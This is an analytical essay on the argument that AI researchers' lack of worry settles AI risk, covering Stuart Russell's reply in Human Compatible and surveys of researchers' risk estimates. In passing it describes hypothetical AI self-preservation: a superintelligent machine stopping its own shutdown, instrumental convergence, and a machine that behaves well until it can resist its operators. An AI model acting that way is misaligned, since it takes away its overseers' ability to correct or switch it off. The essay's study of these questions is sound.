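# The "We're the Experts" Objection to AI Risk and Stuart Russell's Reply

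## The objection and Russell's answer in Human Compatible

The "We're the experts" objection is that nobody else needs to worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, because the people who build AI know it best and are not worried. The name comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers in which Stuart Russell states and answers the objection in about a page.

Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. He is concerned about superintelligence, a machine intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field. Engineers usually build AI by giving a machine an objective and letting it find the means. Russell argues that people cannot write down everything they care about, so a superintelligent machine would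 very effectively pursue a faulty objective at the expense of whatever its makers left out. It would also have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, since "it's hard to fetch the coffee if you're dead." He treats this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The first edition of the textbook, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusion, and he dates his conviction about the risk to 2013.

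The passage on experts is on pages 152 and 153, in chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", where Russell sorts the replies he has met. Some people deny that there is a problem. Others deflect by granting the problem but arguing for doing nothing about it, because nobody can control research, say, or because talk of risk is bad for funding. Others offer a quick fix, such as switching the machine off or sealing it in a box. Russell classes "We're the experts" as denial, which is a slightly odd fit because the arguments grouped with it are about machines or time: that intelligence is not a single scale, that superhuman AI is impossible, that worrying now is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. "We're the experts" is a claim about people, and somebody could accept it without any view on how AI works. That is probably much of its appeal to outsiders, who have few other ways to judge.

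### Three statements of the objection

Russell opens by saying that in every argument over a technology, its supporters claim that "all concerns about risk arise from ignorance". He then quotes three examples and names the people responsible, though a few pages earlier he had left unnamed some well-known researchers with sillier arguments.

The earliest is an essay that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published in the online magazine Backchannel on 9 December 2014. Russell quotes a passage about weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms, which he soon afterwards treats as a charge of Luddism. Etzioni writes that new technology has always frightened people because they do not know how it will affect their livelihoods and their sense of self, and "our fearful minds fill in the details". Nothing in the passage concerns what researchers believe. Elsewhere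 in the essay, Etzioni argues from the technology itself. In extracts that his department at the University of Washington posted as *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, he objects that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy", and points out that the programs of the day could not pass a fourth-grade science test. Russell's excerpt omits these arguments, which are substantive whether or not they are right.

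Erik Sofge's *Popular Science* article *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) comes much closer to what Russell has in mind. It was published on 30 January 2015, two days after Bill Gates said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he did not "understand why some people aren't concerned", a remark also reported in Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015). Sofge printed answers from Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, who had founded the start-up Vicarious; Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. He said he had picked them for their work in machine learning, without regard to their published opinions. He concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" are "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future", and asked why we should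 let Gates convince us otherwise if the people closest to the work give the subject low priority.

Russell replies that Sofge had a sample of four people, all of whom had told him that keeping AI safe in the long run mattered. The evidence for this is uneven, and it is clearest for LeCun. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes LeCun as saying that however unlikely and distant an AI uprising may be, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". Alexander does not give the source, but the words very probably come from Sofge's interview, because LeCun discusses Musk and refers to Bengio in them, as he did in an answer Sofge describes. Bengio, by Sofge's account, spoke about the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown", which fits Russell's claim loosely. (Bengio's views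 later changed a great deal.) Sofge headed George's reply with the line that superintelligence will not "be created suddenly or by accident", which is a point about pace. Sofge's reading of Phoenix conflicts with Russell's claim, since he wrote that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence and that it was "simply not on their radar".

So Russell's claim holds for LeCun and is plausible for Bengio, but the only evidence for it in the case of the two founders of Vicarious is Russell's word. Sofge was also more careful than Russell's excerpt suggests. The excerpt stops just before Sofge allows that these scientists are, at best, "pondering the question" and that "It's not a binary situation."

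Russell's remaining example comes from business. On 27 June 2017 David Kenny, the IBM senior vice president in charge of its Watson AI products, wrote an open letter to the US Congress, where members had recently launched a caucus on AI. Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks* quotes it at length. Kenny disagreed with "fearful prophets" who foresaw mass unemployment or an AI "overlord". He argued that people who "actually do the science of machine intelligence", and apply it in business as IBM had, understand that the technology "does not support the fear-mongering". That argument covers two different fears. Building Watson may teach a company a good deal about what Watson can do, but it less obviously teaches anyone what automation will do to employment. Kenny advised Congress on that subject too, telling it to give up any idea of taxing automation.

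### The argument in premises

Russell boils all this down to one line, "Don't listen to them; we're the experts", and does not take it apart further. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. AI researchers are not worried about superintelligence.
2. The judgement of AI researchers is authoritative on this question.
3. The people who do worry lack that expertise.
4. So everyone else may dismiss the worry.

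Etzioni gives only premise 3, as a theory about why people are afraid. Kenny relies on premise 2 and leaves readers to infer that IBM's engineers are calm. Only Sofge gives the whole argument, and he supports premise 1 with interviews.

Premise 1 could mean that *all* AI researchers are unworried or that *most* are. If it means *all*, premises 1 and 3 are nearly the same claim, and a single worried AI researcher of good standing refutes both. If it means *most*, a few dissenters don't refute it, and only a count could settle the matter. Sofge writes of "genuine A.I. researchers" without qualification, which suggests *all*. The argument also needs something close to *all*, since people who learned that a sizeable minority of experts were alarmed would hardly feel free to stop thinking about the risk.

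### Russell's reply

Russell begins by calling the objection "really an ad hominem argument", one that tries to refute a message "by delegitimizing the messengers". With this charge he disputes the step to the conclusion, not premises 1 and 3. A machine with the wrong objective would be just as dangerous, or as harmless, even if everyone worried about it were a layman. The fairness of the charge is open to dispute, since people defer to experts all the time and are often right to. Rather than defend it, Russell says the objection fails even if one "takes it at face value", as he does in the rest of his reply.

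Russell turns to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Gates, the outsiders whose warnings had made the headlines. All are "very familiar with scientific and technological reasoning", he writes, and Musk and Gates have "supervised and invested in many AI research projects". This is his answer to premise 3, and it is the weakest part of the reply. Familiarity with scientific reasoning is a much lower standard than Sofge's, which was to "grapple with making systems that work at all". Hawking meets the lower standard, but Russell does not suggest that he met Sofge's. Ramez Naam, a writer who had worked at Microsoft, had said of the same three men in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a May 2015 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that none had "worked substantially with AI that I know of". Naam had some basis for saying so about Gates, whom he used to brief on progress in search.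 Sofge reports that Musk had invested in Vicarious, whose founders Sofge interviewed, to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence". The investment gave Musk access, and perhaps good information, but did not make him a researcher.

Russell's stronger examples come from the history of the field. He says it would be "even less plausible" to call Alan Turing, I. J. Good, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky unqualified. Turing laid the mathematical foundations of computing and expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, described in 1965 an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In 1950 Wiener, a mathematician and pioneer of automation, published a plea for human autonomy in the face of technological control.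 Minsky helped organise the 1956 summer programme at Dartmouth College that marks the official beginning of AI.

This answers premise 3 as stated, because some of the people who worried knew the subject as well as anyone then alive. The evidence is weakest for Minsky. Russell names him here without quoting him, and Alexander, in his own list of worried researchers, mentions him only in a note at the end as someone to investigate "for possible inclusion".

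But a defender of the objection can easily tighten premise 3 to require familiarity with current technology. One of the articles that Alexander quotes, from the website Fusion, dismisses Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". By that standard Turing, who died in 1954, is no better qualified than they are, and all four of Russell's pioneers were dead by the time his book came out. To answer the tightened premise, and to address premise 1 at all, Russell needs living researchers who work on current systems and are worried, and he relies on Alexander for those.

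### Alexander's list

Russell cites Alexander's statement that AI researchers, "including some of the leaders in the field", had been raising the issue "from the very beginning". He adds that the list of such people "is now much longer".

Alexander wrote his post, dated 22 May 2015, as an answer to Naam, who had asked what "actual AI researchers" thought and had quoted reassuring statements from Etzioni, LeCun, Michael Littman of Brown University, and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Etzioni denied that a smart computer would have a will of its own, Littman thought it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up and turn on us, and Ng said that most people he talked to saw no path to sentience. The danger Russell describes could come from a machine with none of these traits, as long as somebody got its objective wrong. So these researchers may well have been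 as calm as Naam presented them, but largely about a different danger. LeCun asserted premise 3 itself, saying that most of the people who asked him whether a machine might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers, "or even computer scientists".

Alexander complained that Naam had used "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers as all the other stories", and compiled his own list in response. He included only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or very well respected scientists at large companies. They had to work in AI and machine learning, and to have made several strong statements about a near-term "singularity" (roughly, runaway growth in machine intelligence), extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. He listed twelve people: Russell himself, David McAllester, Hans Moravec, Shane Legg, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter,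 Jürgen Schmidhuber, Richard Sutton, Andrew Davison, Turing and Good.

The list is good evidence for Russell, but not every name on it adds to his case. He had already used Turing and Good, and the first name is his own, which leaves nine. Because the criteria were joined by "or", the list also includes people who expected superintelligence without much fearing it. Moravec looked forward to machines inheriting the world, and Russell's previous chapter treats him as an example of resignation, of simply ceding the future to machines. Sutton told a conference that AIs "will not be under our control" and called for social and legal mechanisms to make this turn out well, but he also thought it inevitable that ordinary humans would matter less.

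Others were worried. McAllester called the prospect of machines designing ever better machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power" and that careful preparation might avert disaster. Schmidhuber, asked about AI risk, said that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". If premise 1 means that every serious AI researcher is calm, any one of these statements refutes it. If it means that most are, twelve hand-picked names are no better evidence of the proportion than Naam's four were.

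Alexander knew this, and he disliked setting one list against another. The second half of his post argues that the two sides barely disagreed. The sceptics, as he read them, kept saying that human-level AI was a long way off and that banning research would be foolish, and the people most concerned about risk agreed with both points. Several well-known sceptics also wanted some precautionary work, including LeCun, in the words quoted earlier, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who told the American broadcaster NPR that even a small chance of some of these scenarios made it "worth investing time and effort to be proactive". Alexander did find a disagreement about whether researchers could deal with the problem when they came to it, or whether a sudden jump in ability would leave them no time.

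The signatures on a 2015 open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI also suggest that researchers saw something to work on, though signing did not commit anyone to a fear of extinction. A blogger's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015) names LeCun and Bengio among the signatories, along with Etzioni, the first of Russell's three examples. Surveys are needed to measure how many researchers were worried, and how much. Etzioni ran one in 2016, and Russell and a co-author disputed his use of it in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

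### The shorter version in IEEE Spectrum

Russell has made this reply more than once, about different people. He gave an early version in his comments to Gizmodo on Kenny's letter. Speaking of the economists who expected job losses, he said that one could not dismiss the "fearful prophets" with "ad hominem insults". In October 2019, the month the book was published, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran his article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which he based on chapter 6.

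| Version | Whom Russell answers | Worried people he names | Current AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo, June 2017 | Kenny | Turing, Wiener, Minsky, Gates, Musk | "a great many of the current leaders", unnamed |
| *Human Compatible*, October 2019 | Etzioni, Sofge, Kenny | Musk, Hawking and Gates; then Turing, Good, Wiener and Minsky | Alexander's list |
| *IEEE Spectrum*, October 2019 | Etzioni | Hawking and Musk; then Gates, Good, Minsky, Turing and Wiener | None |

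In the book, Russell groups Gates with Musk and Hawking as a man who understands technology. In the magazine, he moves Gates, and only Gates, to the group with Turing and the other pioneers, whom it would be even less plausible to call "unqualified to discuss AI". He doesn't explain the change.

The cuts matter more, because removing Sofge and Kenny also removes the phrase "We're the experts", and Russell presents his target as the assertion that concerns about risk "arise from ignorance", which is premise 3. Without Alexander's list, the passage no longer challenges premise 1. Anyone who went by the article's headline would think that Russell accepted much of it, and that many experts were telling the public not to worry.

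## What surveys show AI researchers believe

Etzioni tried to settle premise 1 with a survey, which he cited as evidence in a September 2016 article called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, had sent an anonymous form on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who hold the title for significant work in AI, usually over at least ten years. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a page by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, records the wording and the answers. The form gave a definition of superintelligence by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had drawn wide attention to the risk, followed by a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

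Eighty Fellows replied, or 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years and 20 (25%) chose never. It is accurate to say that 92.5% of respondents think superintelligence is more than 25 years off or will never come, and also that 75% expect it to come eventually. The 54 people who chose more than 25 years make up most of both groups.

Etzioni took the survey to mean that superintelligence is far off, calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In their reply in MIT Technology Review, Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, said the headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". That slightly overstates the result, since respondents could expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable, and the survey didn't offer "perhaps" as an answer.

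Dafoe and Russell's main complaint was that Etzioni had not asked anybody about danger. Russell had answered the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years", and Bostrom had written that the dates experts usually gave were, if anything, too early. Etzioni's reasoning would wrongly imply that neither man considered superintelligence a threat. Dafoe and Russell correctly pointed out that the same logic would lead people to ignore climate change. At most, Etzioni's survey shows that the 20 Fellows who answered "never", a quarter of those who replied, were probably not worried about superintelligence.

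Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that ad hominem attacks had no place in the discussion. He also said that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, and that his article had offered some. He did not address the point that his data were about dates rather than risk.

### The hundred most-cited researchers

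Dafoe and Russell also argued that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked the right people the right question. According to them, he surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

The survey dates from 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that only 29 of the 100 replied, a number that Dafoe and Russell leave out. "More than half" could therefore mean 15 people. For this question, Müller and Bostrom print only averages. The 29 gave a mean probability of 13% to a bad outcome and 8% to an extremely bad one, or 21% together. These averages are consistent with the claim about a majority but don't prove it, because a few very pessimistic answers could produce the same result. Dafoe and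 Russell may have worked from the individual answers, which Müller and Bostrom put online.

The paper's headline figure, a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, needs more careful reading because it pools four groups. Two of them, which supplied 115 of the 170 responses, were people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. These groups averaged 35% and 36%. Members of the Greek AI association, who had no such connection, averaged 19%, close to the figure for the most-cited researchers.

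Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought the subject confused would not reply. At least one of them, the philosopher and well-known AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then sent personal emails to 17 of the top 100 researchers who had not replied, and two responded. Both expected human-level AI sooner than their colleagues did, but two people cannot represent the 69 who still had not replied, and Müller and Bostrom compared only their predicted dates.

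In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie described a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial".

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of the same Berkeley group leads a larger test, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which began in 2016. For the 2022 round, her team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. For the 2023 round, they wrote to every author they could reach from six leading venues and paid $50 for a response. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares the rounds.

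| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 259 on the main timing question | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of the same | Not given | 14% | 9% |
| Share who gave it at least 10% | Not given | 48% | 38% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

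The "extremely bad" figures come from a question about the long run. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Most participants also got one of three questions that explicitly mentioned extinction. In 2023, 1,321 people gave a median probability of 5% to "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 10% among the 661 people asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and 5% among the 655 asked the general question with "within the next 100 years" added.

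Those numbers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together, yet its median is twice as high. This looks like a framing effect, a change in survey answers caused by the question's wording, but the effect is smaller than it appears. Of the people who considered loss of control, 51% gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 47% for the general question. Respondents seem to favour round numbers, so a gap of four percentage points was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

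Answers to the general question had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) quotes the mean for comparison with a lecture audience. The mean is higher because it gives weight to a very worried minority, whereas the median describes a typical researcher. For example, if eleven researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 80%, the median would be the sixth answer, 5%, and the mean would be 178 divided by eleven, or 16.2%. Nobody can answer below zero, so no low answer can offset the 40 and the 80. For premise 1, the 47% who said 10% or more is the more relevant figure.

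Wording had a much larger effect on the forecasts of timing. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at all *tasks* by 2047, but at all *occupations* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues take such gaps as a reason to doubt the forecasts. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates lowered their estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million after reading the odds of some rare events. In *FAQ*, an online defence of the survey's methods, Grace doubts that this explains the 5%, because someone who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1. That seems right for the median, though nobody has tried the experiment on AI researchers.

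Grace concedes another weakness, that nobody knows exactly what the respondents had in mind. The questions either combine extinction with "disempowerment" or give it as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and some written comments suggest that many researchers were thinking of outcomes other than everybody's death. The answers therefore don't support a headline about a 5% chance of *extinction* specifically.

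In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, but 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. This overlap makes it hard to divide the field into worried and unworried researchers.

Grace's team asked 671 people how far others' concerns about future risks were "due to misunderstandings of AI research", and 55% answered almost entirely or to a large extent. Etzioni's explanation of why people are afraid thus has a good deal of support within the field. The team also summarised Russell's argument about faulty objectives. Of those who read the summary, 54% called the problem very important or one of the most important in AI, and 57% thought it harder than other problems, but on the whole they did not think it more valuable to work on today. A researcher can evidently believe both that the public is confused about AI and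 that Russell has found a real problem.

### The people who did not reply

About 85% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not respond. Of the 2,704 who answered the question about long-run outcomes, about 58%, or roughly 1,570 people, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Among all the researchers with working email addresses, that share would be 8.5% if every nonrespondent would have given a lower chance, and 94% if every nonrespondent would have given 5% or more.

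So if premise 1 means that *all* AI researchers are unworried, it is false regardless of what those who didn't reply think, provided that a 5% chance of something like extinction counts as a worry. Alexander's list already included counterexamples, but a critic could dismiss a dozen people as eccentric more easily than 1,570. If the premise means that *most* are unworried, the answer depends on how closely the majority who didn't reply resemble those who did.

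Grace argues that the people who answered the survey were fairly similar to those who didn't. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which means few people could have joined or declined because of their views on extinction, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines produced the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that people who were already very worried did not push the median up, but weaker evidence about sceptics who ignored the invitation. When Grace's team later invited people to explain why they had declined, only 12 did, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected this kind of research to have, such as support for slowing AI down.

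The team also looked up public details of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. This matters because defenders of the objection, such as Kenny, appeal to the people who build AI commercially. The industry researchers who replied gave the same median as academics, 5%. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, but 59% of those who did gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about the same share as in the whole sample. Among people with 20 years or more in their field, the share was 48%.

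Grace ran the survey again in 2024. The *FAQ*, which Grace wrote after a journal published the 2023 paper in October 2025, still described the new results as "coming soon". Kestin and Soares were still using the 2023 figures in March 2026.

### Probabilities and priorities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach of Grace's team. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. In June and July 2024, they asked people who had written AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Asked separately, 87% said that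 AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

The 3% figure shows that very few researchers put extinction first, and O'Donovan and colleagues offer it as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. But the question allowed only one worry per person, so the answers show only what each researcher ranks first. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may well name misinformation instead, because it is already happening. Similarly, most homeowners insure against fire, though few would name it as their biggest worry about the house. Another 4% of researchers named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want and stay under their authority, which is close to Russell's concern. Only 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them.

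The sample has its own problems. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, from 4.3% of the people invited. Grace complains that they report no attempt to measure how the rest of those invited differed, though they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

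Whether most researchers seem worried also depends on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 poll of computational linguists in which 64% rejected the statement that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part. Some respondents may consider a 5% chance plausible while others may not, so this result and the 2023 medians could both be accurate.

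Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found the same tension within a single sample of 111 people, most of them academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% thought such risks were "generally overstated", and 42% thought artificial general intelligence, defined here as AI better at science than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. The first two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve a specialist's attention.

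Field also found that 63% of the sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves, which Russell illustrates with his example of fetching the coffee. People who knew the term better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and may partly reflect that people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. About 10% of those invited took part. Field recruited most of the safety researchers from a fellowship programme on AI safety, but safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and academics and industry researchers mostly agreed that catastrophic risks deserved concern.

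### Catastrophes of different sizes

Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. Late in 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that a standing panel of AI experts made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The probabilities differ enormously, largely because they are for very different events.

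| Harm from AI | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5% | Grace and colleagues, 2023 round |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | Median 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity | By 2100 | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
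| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | 2025–2030 | Mean 21.5%, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Saeri and colleagues |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies take no further precautions. A catastrophe in this sense could be much less severe than extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count, which helps explain why the panel's estimates sound far more alarming than anything in Grace's survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought the death of a tenth of humanity was very unlikely by 2030.

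Saeri and colleagues also asked the panel to choose three top concerns, and the risks ranked differently than they had by expected severity. Overreliance on AI came 8th as a concern but 20th by expected severity. This may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but all of them chose concerns from the full list. Even so, the difference is a reason not to read O'Donovan's 3% as a probability, or the Delphi percentages as a list of what worries experts most.

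Neither panel can show what share of AI researchers is worried, because an "AI expert" need not do technical work on AI and many of the Delphi panellists co-wrote the study. The Forecasting Research Institute also put some of its questions to the general public, which allows a direct check on the idea that concern comes from ignorance. The public put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35%, a little over half the experts' figure.

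## Whether building AI makes someone an authority on its risks

Even if every AI researcher in those surveys had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the objection would still need premise 2, that their judgement is authoritative. An appeal to expert opinion is an argument that a claim is probably true because a relevant expert says so. Logic textbooks used to list it as a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *On a Razor's Edge* (2014), treats it as reasonable but defeasible, meaning it holds until somebody finds a reason to doubt it.

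Walton's scheme has two premises: a source is an expert in the subject a claim belongs to, and the source asserts the claim. A listener may then accept the claim provisionally, subject to six critical questions. If a critic asks one and gets no adequate answer, the argument no longer supports the claim, though some of the questions count only if the critic has evidence behind them. Sofge's *Popular Science* article contains the fullest version of the objection, so that version is the fairest to test.

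| Walton's question | How Sofge's argument does |
|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the source? | Well. All four interviewees worked in machine learning, and LeCun and Bengio later shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour. |
| Field: does the claim belong to the source's field? | Partly. Machine learning covers what programs can do, but not everything that determines whether they endanger people. |
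| Opinion: what did the source say that implies the claim? | Badly. LeCun wanted precautions, and George said only that superintelligence would not arrive suddenly or by accident. |
| Trustworthiness: is the source honest, careful and unbiased? | Unclear. Three of the four worked for companies developing AI, which is a reason to ask but no proof of bias. |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Badly. Legg, McAllester and Russell, among others, did not. |
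| Backup evidence: does evidence support the assertion? | Partly. The interviewees knew how hard it was to make systems work, which is better evidence about timing than about danger. |

The opinion question also applies to Sofge's report that Vicarious was not considering superintelligence. A company may ignore a danger because it is small or distant, or because everyone is busy, and nobody can tell which just from knowing that the founders were working on something else. Walton also complains that newsmagazines often cite "experts" whom no reader can trace. Sofge named the four experts he cited, but his conclusion was about "genuine A.I. researchers", a group that readers could not trace or question.

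The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is much harsher than Walton. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are open to much the same biases. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the barest form of the argument, "an expert says so, therefore it is so", and leaves out the premises that separate good appeals from bad ones. That is a reasonable defence of trusting a doctor, but it helps less with superintelligence, where nearly every judgement is made under uncertainty.

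### Choosing between rival experts

Laypeople who follow the AI debate hear experts contradict one another and cannot tell from their own knowledge who is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence they might use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

Credentials do not help much in deciding whom to trust, because both sides have plenty. Interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But experts who worry about AI can also have interests, such as selling books.

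Agreement among experts adds evidence only if their views are to some extent independent. Suppose an expert would call AI safe with probability 0.8 if it is safe and 0.4 if it is not. One reassuring expert then doubles the odds that AI is safe, since 0.8 divided by 0.4 is 2. Four experts who reached their views separately multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, which takes a listener from even odds to 94%. But if the other three would have agreed with the first whether he was right or wrong, they add nothing, and the listener stays at 2 to 1, or 67%. Goldman shows that even when followers agree with their leader only some of the time, their agreement is evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the leader is right.

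Two of Sofge's four interviewees co-founded the same company, so he had fewer than four independent opinions. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady denies that Goldman's principle is true in general, though he accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomer was right. If someone is repeatedly right in this way, a layperson can recognise their expertise without sharing it. Nobody has such a record on superintelligence, and if the most pessimistic experts are right, no novice will survive to check their predictions. Experts do have records on related questions. Russell mentions that some had not expected a computer to beat the world's best Go players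 until 2097, if ever, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016 and 2017. Such errors are a reason to discount reassurances that superintelligence is far off, but they aren't evidence about how a superintelligent machine would behave.

### Experience with machines that do not exist

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had long studied the failures of intuitive judgement and Klein its successes, but to their surprise, they largely agreed. Skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders can sense that a building is about to collapse, and nurses in neonatal units have spotted dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers and long-term political forecasters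 lack such a regular environment. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated and experienced experts made long-term political forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

Professionals can also be skilled at some parts of their work and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud. The same is plausibly true of AI researchers. People who train models find out fairly soon whether a method works, and learn from it. But nobody has had any feedback on the behaviour of machines much more intelligent than people, so the second condition isn't met. Nobody knows how regular that behaviour would be either, so we can't tell whether the first is.

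The feedback researchers do get may even mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check and spread the disease with his unwashed hands, so his hunches kept coming true. In AI, feedback could instead falsely reassure engineers. If a machine resists its operators only once it is able to, years of good behaviour by weaker machines would lead engineers to wrongly expect the same from stronger ones.

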